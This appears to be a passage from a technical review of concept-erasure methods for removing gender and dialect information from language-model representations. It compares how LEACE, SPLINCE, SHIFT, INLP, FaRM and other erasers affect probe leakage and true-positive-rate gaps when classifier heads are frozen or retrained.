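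LEACE uses the *v* whose reading has the smallest variance. Belrose and colleagues prove that this minimises the average squared change in *h* under every distance measure derived from an inner product, including those that ignore most directions. No other affine eraser that achieves linear guardedness therefore changes any single score by less on average. An orthogonal projection, such as spectral attribute removal (SAL), instead moves each vector to the nearest point where its component along *c* equals the average.

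In the surgeon example, the fixed head's score after an orthogonal projection around the average vector is −0.082 times its score after LEACE. The minus sign reverses every label. The head now correctly identifies 34% of male surgeons and 5% of female ones, and its accuracy is 29%. But a simple rescaling turns one set of erased vectors into the other, so they contain the same information, and the best possible probe of any kind would score the same on both.

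The reversal depends on the units of *h*. If the gender coordinate were ten times as large and the head's weight on it a tenth as large, the original predictions would be identical, but the orthogonal projection would give 0.97 times LEACE's score and therefore the same labels. LEACE's effect on the head doesn't depend on the units. A flip this complete is unlikely with hundreds of dimensions, but the cause is general. A fixed head weights particular directions, and two erasers can leave the same information along different ones.

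Holstege and colleagues designed SPLINCE, called SPLICE in an earlier version, to keep the information that survives erasure where the classifier can use it. Of all the linear erasers that preserve the covariance between *h* and the task label Y, it moves the vectors the least. In the formula above, preserving that covariance adds the condition *v* · *d* = 0, where *d* is the vector of covariances between *h* and Y. LEACE's reading of gender partly reflects occupation, since the two are associated, while SPLINCE's reading has no covariance with occupation.

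In the surgeon example, SPLINCE subtracts 3.44(Z − 0.5) from the score but adds back 1.03 times the first coordinate's distance from its mean. This keeps the covariance between the score and the true occupation at 0.65, whereas LEACE would reduce it to 0.32. But the resulting score is 2.03 times LEACE's, so only the head's apparent confidence changes. The predicted labels are the same, and the 29-point gap remains. With more dimensions or more labels, the two methods can give different predictions, and SPLINCE's may be more accurate, but preserving the covariance with occupation does not guarantee equal recognition across groups within an occupation.

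The choice of projection matters most for language models, because their last layers usually stay unchanged. Holstege and colleagues compared SPLINCE with LEACE and SAL on Meta's Llama language models without retraining the output layer. They report that SPLINCE outperformed earlier methods on benchmarks including Bias in Bios and WinoBias. WinoBias tests whether a system can match a pronoun to the correct one of two occupations, both when the answer fits a gender stereotype and when it doesn't. The results support their argument that preserving task information helps when the last layer is fixed. They also prove that the choice between such projections stops mattering when the last layer is refitted without regularisation.

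### Removing gender features by hand

Another approach starts from the classifier head and identifies which of its inputs it should not use. SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise, such as female pronouns.

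SHIFT's developers tested it on an extreme version of Bias in Bios. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted occupation perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The developers trained a linear head on the internal vectors of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and estimated which features contributed most to the head's accuracy. They inspected 67 features, judged 55 irrelevant to occupation, and set those to zero inside the model while leaving the head unchanged. In an optional step, they retrained the head on the same biased data with those features still set to zero. They repeated this with Gemma-2-2B, removing 43 of 46 features.

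| Classifier | Occupation accuracy | Answers that match gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Pythia, SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Pythia, SHIFT and retrained head | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Gemma, original | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemma, SHIFT | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemma, SHIFT and retrained head | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |

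The middle column is the share of people who are either men labeled "professor" or women labeled "nurse" by the classifier. It resembles a probe score but is computed from the head's predictions, so it is directly related to the TPR gaps. With four groups of equal size, it equals ½ plus half the average of two gaps: men's TPR advantage among professors and women's among nurses. For Pythia, that average fell from 0.75 to 0.08 with the head unchanged, and to 0.04 after retraining.

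Since the average is signed, gaps in opposite directions cancel. Gemma's 51.5% implies an average of 0.03, but one of the four groups still received the right label only half the time. Setting features to zero probably also shifted the scores towards one occupation, a shift that a retrained head can correct. After retraining, both models were nearly as good as heads trained on balanced data, which reached 93.0% and 95.0%.

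The retrained head did not resume using gender, even though gender perfectly predicted the label in its training data. By contrast, much of the TPR gap returned when Belrose and colleagues refitted a head after LEACE. The two experiments differ in too many ways to credit SHIFT alone for the better result. One had two occupations and the other had 28, and SHIFT edits the model at many points before the head. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which applies SHIFT with autoencoders specialised for particular subjects and selects features automatically, also attributes most of the improvement to removing the features. The gains persisted after retraining but were smaller.

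*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turns SHIFT into a benchmark. It automates the choice of features and leaves the biased head in place. The score is the gain in accuracy on balanced data, divided by the gain that a head trained on balanced data would achieve. The original experiment scores 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma by that formula. Gemma's gender figure was the better of the two, which made its result look more favorable than this score does.

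A 2025 critique, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, argues that the task is too easy to show much. Ten of the 55 features removed from Pythia came from the embedding layer, where the model has looked up a vector for each token but not yet processed the context. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% in the worst group, close to the figures for all 55, while removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

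The critique's author tried a simpler method that needed no autoencoder, deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and then training a head on the biased data with vectors from Pythia's first layer. The head reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% in the worst group, slightly above SHIFT with retraining. With vectors from the fourth layer, which SHIFT's developers had used, accuracy was only 86.5%. In another model, a head that bypassed the layers and took only the average of the token embeddings as input, with gendered tokens removed, reached 92.7%.

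In De-Arteaga and colleagues' original study, deleting much the same words left large gaps. That comparison supports the critique, because telling surgeons from physicians is harder than telling nurses from professors, which takes little more than vocabulary, and so leaves more room for indirect signs of gender. A commenter on the critique accepts its main point but still thinks the experiment was informative, since SHIFT might have failed even on nurses and professors. The commenter worries, though, that SHIFT may have succeeded only because it amounted to deleting gendered words. SHIFT does have the advantage that a person inspecting features may discover an unwanted signal that nobody had thought to delete.

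*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the professions-and-gender task, comparing SHIFT with CircuitLasso, a faster way to find the features that a classifier uses. CircuitLasso's occupation accuracy was comparable to SHIFT's or slightly better, both with the original head and with a retrained one. Its answers matched gender close to 50% of the time. The same objection about word deletion applies to these results.

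### Erasing in the middle of a network

If an engineer erases gender just before the head, only the head processes the edited vectors. If the engineer erases it at an earlier layer, all the later layers still process the information that remains.

Layers after the erasure may make gender linearly readable again. In the earlier one-number example, *h* is 1 or −9 for men and −1 or 9 for women, and averages zero in both groups. Many networks contain units that output max(0, *x*), and a layer can use two of them to compute max(0, *h*) − max(0, *h* − 1). The result is 1 for nine men in ten and one woman in ten, and 0 for everyone else, so a linear probe can predict gender from the next layer even though it could not from *h*. If the engineer erases gender only from BERT's summary vector, the next layer can also copy it back from the vectors for "she" or "husband".

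*Amnesic Probing* (2020) measured this kind of recovery for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. It used INLP to remove the information from one layer of BERT, then trained new probes on each later layer. When BERT could read the word in question and the removal was in any of the first seven layers, the later probes were only 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points less accurate than probes on an unedited model. A probe at the edited layer would have missed this recovery. When the input masked the word, the pattern reversed, and later layers recovered much less after an edit in the lower layers than after one in the upper layers.

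The later layers may also receive vectors unlike those in training. A drop in performance could then mean either that the model needed the erased information or that the edit damaged something else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that amnesic probing assumes the eraser removes the target property without damaging anything else. INLP often fails to do this. Belrose and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds to remove part-of-speech information from one BERT layer. This eliminated 360 dimensions, but a probe still scored above the majority baseline. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The choice of eraser also changed where BERT appeared to use the information. INLP edits harmed word prediction most at layer 6, whereas LEACE edits made little difference up to layer 8 and had their largest effect at layer 11.

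Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information from every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. An edit at one layer changes the inputs to the next, so erasers fitted separately on the original model may fail when used together. They therefore fitted the first eraser, ran the edited vectors through the next layer, fitted the second eraser on the result, and so on. They measured how many bits the model needed to encode each byte of text, where fewer is better.

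| Model | Unedited | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect, so these models depend heavily on the directions that encode parts of speech. LEACE and SAL are both designed to prevent a linear probe from recovering the erased concept, yet SAL raised LLaMA 7B's loss by about 1.5 bits per byte more than LEACE did. Belrose and colleagues conclude that SAL damages more of the other information in the vectors, and that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated how much the models rely on parts of speech.

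The last column gives the loss from predicting each token from its overall frequency alone. Missing information can't explain a higher loss than that, because a predictor without any context could match it. With SAL, all seven models in the study did worse than this baseline, and even with LEACE three of the four Pythia models did. At least part of the increase must come from the unchanged layers processing the edited vectors incorrectly. Gender is a much narrower concept than part of speech and takes up fewer directions, so erasing it should do less harm. Belrose and colleagues list tests on narrower concepts, with measures of the network's behaviour, as future work.

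## Erasure with a classifier retrained on the erased representation

A retrained head, unlike a frozen one, learns new weights to predict occupations from the erased vectors. If those vectors still contain information about gender that improves the predictions, the retrained head is likely to use it, even if the original head didn't.

### What a new head can find

Gender helps to predict an occupation whenever men and women hold it at different rates. A head might be trained on the earlier example, in which 90% of the men and 10% of the women are surgeons and everyone else is a nurse. If a biography's wording fits both occupations equally well, the odds that it describes a surgeon are 9 to 1 for a man and 1 to 9 for a woman. The most accurate head labels such a man a surgeon and such a woman a nurse, so it misses more of the female surgeons and male nurses. If the training set has as many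 women as men in every occupation, gender alone doesn't change the odds, and using it improves the head's accuracy much less. The benefit of using gender therefore depends on the head's training data, which erasing gender from the vectors does not change.

Linear erasers can leave a lot of gender information that a nonlinear head can use. In *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022), a neural network identified gender with 99.6% accuracy from the original BERT vectors of Bias in Bios and with 94.9% accuracy after INLP.

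A linear head can also use gender differences within an occupation. Linear guardedness requires every linear score to have the same average for men and women overall, but a large difference among surgeons can cancel against a small, opposite one in other occupations. Suppose 5% of men and 5% of women are surgeons. If male surgeons' "surgeon" scores average 0.95 higher than female surgeons', and women in all other occupations average 0.05 higher than men, the overall averages are equal. This score doesn't help a linear gender probe, but the head still correctly identifies male surgeons more often than female surgeons. Such cancellation is much more limited with only two occupations of similar size, so results for nurses and surgeons may not hold for 28 occupations.

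Some of the remaining signals are proxies, words that describe someone's work but also hint at gender. To find them, Orgad and colleagues deleted first names and gendered terms from biographies, then trained logistic regression to predict gender from the remaining words. They deleted the most predictive words and repeated the process. Words that pointed to women included "nurse" and "children", and words that pointed to men included "computer" and "software". Since many of these words indicate an occupation, they repeated the procedure on nurses alone. Among nurses, "midwife" and "faculty" pointed to women, and "emergency" and "mental" to men. An eraser that removed all trace of these words would also remove information about what a nurse does.

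### When the choice of linear eraser stops mattering

LEACE, SAL and SPLINCE can produce very different predictions when the classifier head is frozen. Holstege and colleagues proved that these differences vanish if someone refits a linear head on the erased vectors without regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

Let A and B be two projections with the same kernel, meaning that they reduce the same directions to zero. If two biographies have the same vector after A, their original vectors differ only along these directions, so they also have the same vector after B. Therefore, B*h* = FA*h* for some linear map F. F is invertible because the same argument holds with A and B swapped.

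Now take any head with weights *w* on the vectors from A. On the vectors from B, use the weights F⁻ᵀ*w*, where F⁻ᵀ is the transpose of F's inverse. The score of every biography stays the same:

(F⁻ᵀ*w*) · (B*h*) = (F⁻ᵀ*w*) · (FA*h*) = *w* · (A*h*).

Every head available after A therefore has an exact counterpart after B, and vice versa. Without a penalty, the training loss depends only on the scores and the true labels, so the minimum loss is the same after either eraser. If only one set of weights reaches that minimum, the two refitted heads make identical predictions on both the training data and new biographies. With 28 occupations, the same argument applies to each occupation's weights.

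For a binary attribute, LEACE, SAL and SPLINCE all have the same one-dimensional kernel. Under these conditions, classifiers retrained after each eraser make identical predictions and so have identical TPR gaps, which means none of the erasers can be fairer than the others. If a study refits unpenalised linear heads after each eraser and finds different gaps, the cause must be incomplete training.

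The theorem doesn't cover erasers with different kernels, such as INLP, which removes many more directions. It also doesn't cover logistic regression on training data that a linear head can classify perfectly, because larger weights then always reduce the loss and no minimum exists. For a neural-network head, the first layer can absorb F, so the best attainable loss is again the same for both sets of vectors. But training may not get equally close to that loss on both sets, just as rescaling alone changed what Gupta and colleagues' networks learned.

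Regularisation is the most common exception. An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the squared length of *w* to the loss, and heads that give the same scores after different erasures usually have weights of different lengths. In the earlier two-coordinate surgeon example, the weights must be 1.56 times as long after SAL as after LEACE to give the same scores, but only 0.61 times as long after SPLINCE. The L2 penalty is therefore 2.4 times LEACE's after SAL and 0.38 times after SPLINCE, so a penalised head can use the task information that SPLINCE preserves with a smaller penalty.

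### Varying the association between gender and occupation

Holstege and colleagues tested penalised heads on a version of Bias in Bios with two labels, professor and everyone else. They drew training sets of 75,000 biographies, half of them of professors. The conditions ranged from one in which half the men and half the women were professors to one in which 90% of the men and 10% of the women were professors. Gender and profession were unrelated in the test data, so a head that used gender as a shortcut would lose accuracy. For each condition, they fine-tuned BERT, erased gender from its output, and refitted a logistic regression with an L2 penalty.

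As the association grew stronger, heads refitted after SPLINCE became more accurate than those refitted after LEACE or SAL, both overall and in the worst group. At 90%, the squared covariance between the vectors and the profession label was only 7% of the original after LEACE and 0.1% after SAL, while SPLINCE preserves all of it by design. When the researchers fixed the penalty at a very low value, the differences between the erasers disappeared, as the theorem predicts. In the main experiment, they had chosen the penalty that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. This requires gender labels, and a head tuned only for overall accuracy might do worse.

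They also ran the erasers on all 28 occupations, with both the original head and a refitted one. The table gives TPR gaps in percentage points, averaged over three training runs:

| Eraser | Gap, original head | Gap, refitted head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.20 | 14.24 |
| SAL | 13.26 | 12.90 |
| LEACE | 12.12 | 13.13 |
| SPLINCE | 12.36 | 13.27 |

Refitting undid about half of the improvement from LEACE and SPLINCE but slightly increased the improvement from SAL. The three erasers ended up within 0.4 points of each other, with standard errors of up to 0.26. Their accuracies were nearly identical, at 81.5% to 81.6%. Holstege and colleagues suggest that the erasers performed alike despite the penalty because gender and occupation are less strongly associated across the 28 occupations than in the professor experiment.

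### Replacing the head of a debiased model

Orgad and colleagues provide the most direct test of what happens when someone replaces a debiased model's head. They debiased their models by changing the training data, without an eraser. They fine-tuned RoBERTa together with a linear head on one of four versions of Bias in Bios:

- the original biographies
- a subsampled set, which discards people of the more common gender in each occupation until the numbers are equal
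- an oversampled set, which repeats people of the less common gender instead
- a scrubbed set, without first names and gendered words

They then froze RoBERTa and trained a new linear head on its vectors for the original biographies, whichever version they had used for RoBERTa.

The table gives compression, where higher means more leakage, and the paper's two summaries of the TPR gaps: their correlation with the share of women and the sum of their absolute values. The results are averages over ten fine-tuned models, with ten new heads for each.

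| RoBERTa's training data | Compression | Correlation, first head | Correlation, new head | Sum of gaps, first head | Sum of gaps, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.16 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 2.15 | 2.59 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 2.02 | 1.99 |

Subsampling had by far the largest effect with the first head. It lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32 and the sum of the gaps by a third, but compression changed by less than the variation between training runs. When Orgad and colleagues trained a new head on unbalanced data, the correlation rose back to 0.70 and about 70% of the reduction in the gaps disappeared. RoBERTa's vectors still contained the gender information, but the first head had made little use of it because gender did little to help predict the labels in the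 subsampled data. The researchers call this kind of debiasing superficial.

Oversampling seemed modestly successful with the first head, but it made gender easier to extract. The new head also had larger gaps than one trained on vectors from the undebiased model. Orgad and colleagues suggest that repeating the same few biographies encourages RoBERTa to learn the correlations in them.

Scrubbing is the closest of these methods to erasure, since it removes information about gender and leaves the imbalance between occupations in place. It lowered compression the most, and a moderate improvement remained after the head was replaced. The new head's gaps added up to 1.99, about 20% less than for the undebiased model, and their correlation with the share of women was still 0.71. A linear probe still identified gender with 68.8% accuracy, compared with 90.7% without scrubbing.

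The four sums rank in the same order as compression with the new head, but not with the first. In this experiment, leakage was therefore a better guide to how unfair a model could become with a new head than to how unfair it already was. Other measures fit less well. After retraining, the subsampled models had the largest gaps in false positive rates but the second-lowest compression.

Occupation accuracy stayed between 85% and 86% throughout, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain these changes. Part of each sum is sampling noise, so the true proportional changes in the gaps may be larger than those in the table.

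In a further experiment, the researchers held leakage exactly constant. They left the pretrained RoBERTa unchanged, with a compression of 10.12, and trained only linear heads on its vectors:

| Head's training data | Correlation | Sum of gaps | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 3.09 | 82.4% |
| Subsampled | 0.16 | 1.62 | 83.1% |
| Oversampled | 0.44 | 1.55 | 81.5% |
| Scrubbed | 0.81 | 3.15 | 80.7% |

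Balancing the head's training data roughly halved the gaps without removing any gender information from the vectors, but scrubbing that data did not reduce the gaps. Subsampling slightly raised accuracy, probably because the test data were also balanced. Balancing the data is therefore a serious alternative to erasure for an organisation that trains its own head and has gender labels. It doesn't protect an organisation that publishes vectors, whose users may train on unbalanced data.

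Orgad and colleagues ran a similar test on coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. The models scored 6.6 points higher in F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on those that didn't. Adding copies of the training sentences with male terms replaced by female ones cut the difference to 2.3 points and lowered compression from 1.98 to 1.50. With a new head trained on the original data, the difference was 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the undebiased model. The debiasing had changed the vectors themselves, and much of the improvement lasted after retraining. The probe predicted whether an occupation is stereotypically male or female, not anyone's actual gender, which may be why its results matched the outcomes more closely.

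### TPR gaps after LEACE and INLP

Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE reduced the root-mean-square TPR gap from 0.198 to 0.084, apparently with the original head. When they refitted the logistic regression on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, while accuracy rose only from 77.3% to 78.1%.

Refitting the head undid much of LEACE's benefit in both Belrose and colleagues' study and Holstege and colleagues'. With the original head, LEACE reduced the gap by 58% in the first study but by only 15% in the second. One possible reason for the difference is that Belrose and colleagues used a frozen BERT, whereas Holstege and colleagues first fine-tuned theirs to predict occupations.

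*Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* reports results for INLP using new neural networks trained on the erased vectors, one to predict gender and another to predict occupation. The paper also introduces the second eraser in the table, FaRM, which trains a network to push apart the vectors of people of the same gender, so that closeness between vectors no longer indicates gender.

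| BERT vectors | Gender probe | Occupation accuracy | Root-mean-square TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.6% | 80.9% | 0.171 |
| INLP | 94.9% | 77.8% | 0.096 |
| FaRM | 55.6% | 55.8% | 0.079 |

INLP lowered the probe's accuracy by less than 5 points and the gap by 44%. FaRM lowered the probe's accuracy by a further 39 points, almost to the majority baseline of 53.9%, but the gap fell by only another 0.017, and occupation accuracy dropped by 22 points. If leakage determined the gap, FaRM's further drop in probe accuracy should have reduced the gap far more than INLP's did.

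INLP's gap with a new head was also much smaller than LEACE's 0.158. INLP removes many directions and LEACE removes one, so INLP may remove more of the signals within occupations. This explanation is only plausible, because the two results come from different studies with different kinds of head.

On FastText vectors, which come from a simpler word-based model, INLP left a gap of 0.089 and a probe accuracy of 67.4%. FaRM reportedly reduced the gap to 0.006, with probe accuracy at 57.6% and occupation accuracy at 54.8%. Sampling error in the smaller occupations would probably produce a larger gap than that, unless the classifier recognised almost nobody in them.

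FaRM's developers fine-tuned BERT on the occupation labels without any erasure and reported an F1 score of 99.9% for occupations and a TPR gap of 0.001. The F1 score is far above the 86% accuracy of Orgad and colleagues' fine-tuned models, which suggests that the text still contained the job titles. Even so, the result illustrates the conflict between fairness measures. The model had almost no TPR gap because it made almost no errors, but its demographic-parity differences still added up to 0.46.

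### When the protected attribute predicts the task

The FaRM paper also varies how strongly the protected attribute is associated with the task. It uses DIAL, a collection of tweets labelled happy or sad, with dialect (African-American or standard American English) as a proxy for the author's race. African-American English accounts for half of the happy tweets in the balanced version, and for 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones in the most uneven version.

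| Happy tweets in African-American English | Race probe after FaRM | Sentiment accuracy after FaRM | TPR gap before | TPR gap after FaRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.2% | 74.8% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 69.9% | 73.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 69.0% | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 52.1% | 63.5% | 0.41 | 0.14 |

Erasure reduced the gap in every version, with the largest reduction, 0.27, in the most uneven one. The remaining gap grew with the association. It did not increase with leakage, and was largest where the probe was closest to chance.

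The probe's 52.1% accuracy also understates the leakage. The demographic-parity differences for the two labels added up to 0.22, so the share of tweets the head labelled happy differed by 11 percentage points between the groups. If the groups are equal in size, race can be guessed from the head's predictions alone with 55.5% accuracy, which is higher than the probe achieved with the full vectors.

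### Nonlinear erasers compared

Saillenfest and Lemberger compared three nonlinear erasers on Bias in Bios and DIAL. KRaM works much like FaRM but keeps the overall spread of the vectors roughly constant. LEOPARD, their own method, projects the vectors onto a chosen number of dimensions in which the groups' distributions look as similar as possible. A cascaded version first removes linear information with a form of LEACE. They trained new neural-network heads on the erased vectors and averaged the results over five runs.

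| Dataset and eraser | Probe accuracy | Task accuracy | Root-mean-square TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios, none | 99.4% | 79.5% | 0.156 |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 0.073 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 0.065 |
| LEOPARD, 10 dimensions | 58.8% | 53.4% | 0.066 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0.082 |
| DIAL, none | 88.0% | 75.8% | 0.150 |
| FaRM | 53.7% | 73.9% | 0.071 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 73.9% | 0.066 |
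| LEOPARD, 15 dimensions | 56.8% | 67.4% | 0.042 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 15 dimensions | 57.2% | 70.2% | 0.051 |

All the erasers greatly reduced both leakage and the gap, so the two are broadly related. But probe accuracy did not predict which eraser left the smallest gap. On Bias in Bios, the eraser with the lowest probe accuracy left the largest gap of the four. On DIAL, both versions of LEOPARD had higher probe accuracy than FaRM and KRaM but smaller gaps. The standard deviations of the gaps were 0.005 or less, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the larger differences.

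The ranking of methods also depends on the outcome measure. Cascaded LEOPARD with 50 dimensions had the largest gap on Bias in Bios, but its gaps had the weakest correlation with the share of women in each occupation, at 0.008 compared with 0.31 for FaRM. Its gaps therefore showed almost no tendency to favour the more common gender in an occupation.

Part of this mismatch may come from the probes. Saillenfest and Lemberger also measured description length, the bit count used to calculate the compression score. A longer description means less leakage. On Bias in Bios, FaRM had the longest description, at 237 kilobits, and so left the least gender information. Both versions of LEOPARD left the most, with descriptions of about 193 kilobits. Although the two versions had almost equal description lengths, their gaps were 0.066 and 0.082.

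The heads' predictions also suggest that the probe was weak. After cascaded LEOPARD with 50 dimensions, the demographic-parity differences over the 28 occupations added up to 0.29. This means that gender can be guessed from predicted occupation alone with a balanced accuracy of about 57%. For the other three erasers, the figure is 57% or 58%. The probe, whose accuracy of 54.1% was barely above the 53.5% for a blind guess, therefore probably missed much of the leakage. The four erasers may have differed less in leakage than their probe scores suggest.

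All four also made occupation prediction much worse. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to between 51% and 56%. Always answering "professor" is right about 30% of the time, so the heads lost about half or more of their advantage over that guess. Cascaded LEOPARD kept accuracy at 70.1% with 250 dimensions and 72.7% with 350, but the gaps were 0.106 and 0.104. Much of the further narrowing of the gap at lower dimensions may come from heads classifying fewer people of either gender correctly.

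DIAL provides better evidence that erasure can make a retrained classifier fairer. Its two racial groups have happy and sad tweets in equal proportions, so removing race doesn't have to remove information about sentiment. FaRM and KRaM cut the gap between the groups by more than half and lost only about 2 points of accuracy.

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023) introduced KRaM in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*. On DIAL, they found that the demographic parity difference fell from 0.26 to 0.08 and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.4%. They caution that erasure does not necessarily guarantee fairness, and that using it for fairness requires analyzing the risks and biases in the particular application.

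Erasers published in 2026 are designed to lose less task information. Akbari and colleagues built Obliviator to reduce the dependence between the vectors and gender in many small steps. If occupation labels are available, its training objective also rewards dependence between the vectors and occupation. In their plots, men's and women's vectors overlap within each occupation after erasure, which would lower the limit on the TPR gap. But the objective measures dependence on gender across all biographies together, not within each occupation, so the overlap is worth checking on each dataset by measuring conditional leakage and the new head's TPR gaps.

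## Studies comparing probe leakage with unequal outcomes

Comparing a few erasers can show that leakage and the TPR gap don't always change together, but not how closely the two are related in general. Several studies have measured leakage and outcomes across a wider range of systems, including some whose developers did not try to hide the protected attribute. Their results range from no correlation to a strong one, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they compare.

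### Eight ways to train the same classifier

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, trained a small encoder and a task head on fixed vectors from a pretrained model. One task was to label tweets as happy or sad, with dialect as a proxy for the author's race. The other was to predict a person's occupation from the 28 in Bias in Bios. In the training tweets, 40% were happy and in African-American English, 40% were sad and in standard American English, and the other two combinations made up 10% each. The test tweets had equal numbers of all four combinations.

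They trained the classifier in eight ways. One was ordinary training, and four others try to remove group information from the representation: INLP, adversarial training with three adversaries, and two forms of contrastive learning. Both contrastive forms pull together the vectors of examples with the same task label and mix the vectors of different groups. One mixes the groups across the whole dataset, and the other does so separately within each label.

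Two methods try to equalise the predictions without directly constraining the representation. FairBatch changes how often each group's examples appear in training, and EOGLB adds a penalty based on differences between the groups' losses. The last method, Gate, gives the network each person's group as an extra input and balances the training data so that the network doesn't learn to rely on stereotypes.

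Shen and colleagues then trained a new neural-network probe on each encoder's output. The table gives its accuracy and the root-mean-square TPR gap in percentage points, averaged over five training runs:

| Training method | Tweets, leakage | Tweets, gap | Biographies, leakage | Biographies, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| INLP | 86.7% | 14.4 | 97.6% | 11.4 |
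| Adversarial | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| Contrastive, whole dataset | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |
| Contrastive, within labels | 80.1% | 15.9 | 84.9% | 14.8 |
| FairBatch | 88.4% | 9.4 | 98.0% | 10.5 |
| EOGLB | 85.7% | 9.9 | 97.2% | 11.6 |
| Gate | 100% | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 |

FairBatch cut the outcome gap on tweets by three-quarters without changing leakage. Contrastive learning over the whole dataset reduced leakage on biographies by 22 points but did not shrink the gap. On tweets, the same contrastive method lowered probe accuracy to near the 50% chance level, but its gap was still larger than Gate's, even though a probe can identify the author's group perfectly from Gate's representation.

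To measure how leakage relates to the gap, Shen and colleagues sorted the methods into five families, fitted a normal distribution to each method's five runs, and drew 20,000 points from each family. The correlation between low leakage and a low gap was 0.072 for tweets and −0.222 for biographies, so in the biographies, systems with more leakage tended to have slightly smaller gaps. Shen and colleagues concluded that leakage and the gap have little or no linear relation.

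The random draws give each family equal weight but add no information beyond the 40 trained models behind each figure. Across the eight averages in the table, the plain correlation is 0.10 for tweets (95% interval about −0.65 to 0.75) and −0.58 for biographies (about −0.91 to 0.21). Eight points therefore can't rule out a moderate relation in either direction, and the individual pairs of methods are better evidence than the coefficients. One clear case where leakage is low but the gap hasn't shrunk is enough to refute the claim that low leakage guarantees a smaller gap.

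### Did the choice of methods decide the result?

Three of the eight methods, FairBatch, EOGLB and Gate, aim to reduce the gap in outcomes without reducing leakage, and Gate has 100% leakage by design. Including them makes a strong positive correlation between leakage and the gap unlikely. Comparing such a mix of methods is a fair test for an auditor who has only a probe score and doesn't know how the developers trained the system. It is less relevant to an engineer who wants to know whether more erasure will shrink the gap.

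For the engineer's question, the comparison should include only ordinary training and the four methods that clean the representation. Across those five averages, the correlation rises to 0.48 for tweets but remains negative for biographies, at −0.37. So the choice of methods may explain the missing correlation on tweets, but it doesn't explain why the methods with the least leakage on biographies had some of the largest gaps. Five averages are too few to support further conclusions.

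Three other features of the study made a correlation harder to find. Five of the eight methods have between 97% and 100% leakage on biographies, so most of the comparison covers a range of 3 points. The researchers also chose the settings for each method that came closest to perfect accuracy and a zero gap on development data. This is sensible for finding good classifiers, but it removes the settings with large gaps, and every method except ordinary training ended up with a gap between 9.4 and 15.9 points on tweets. Finally, the probe predicted gender across all occupations at once, so the researchers did not measure conditional leakage, which the contrastive method that works within labels is meant to reduce.

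Part of the result on biographies may reflect a weakness of contrastive learning. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with two, four, six and eight occupations. Contrastive learning offered one of the best combinations of accuracy and equality when the only occupations were nurse and surgeon, but the worst when there were eight. They suggest that the method works poorly when it has to separate many classes and mix the genders at the same time.

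### The same models, probed on other data

Orgad and colleagues found a much closer relation between probe leakage and unequal outcomes among their RoBERTa models, which they debiased by changing the training biographies. In a follow-up, *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) asked whether that relation depended on the probe's data. They kept the occupation task and its outcome measures but computed compression on WinoBias, a set of short constructed sentences in which pronouns refer to workers.

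The table gives *r*², the share of the variation in each outcome that a linear relation with compression accounts for:

| Outcome on Bias in Bios | Compression on biographies | Compression on WinoBias |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of TPR gaps | 0.449 | 0.002 |
| Correlation of TPR gaps with share of women | 0.304 | 0.022 |
| Separation | 0.165 | 0.001 |
| Sufficiency | 0.567 | 0.025 |

Sufficiency measures whether predictions are equally reliable for both groups, for instance whether men and women labelled as surgeons are equally likely to be surgeons. Of the nine outcome measures, it was the most closely related to compression when the probe used the biographies. When the probe used WinoBias, all nine were almost unrelated to compression, with no *r*² above 0.030.

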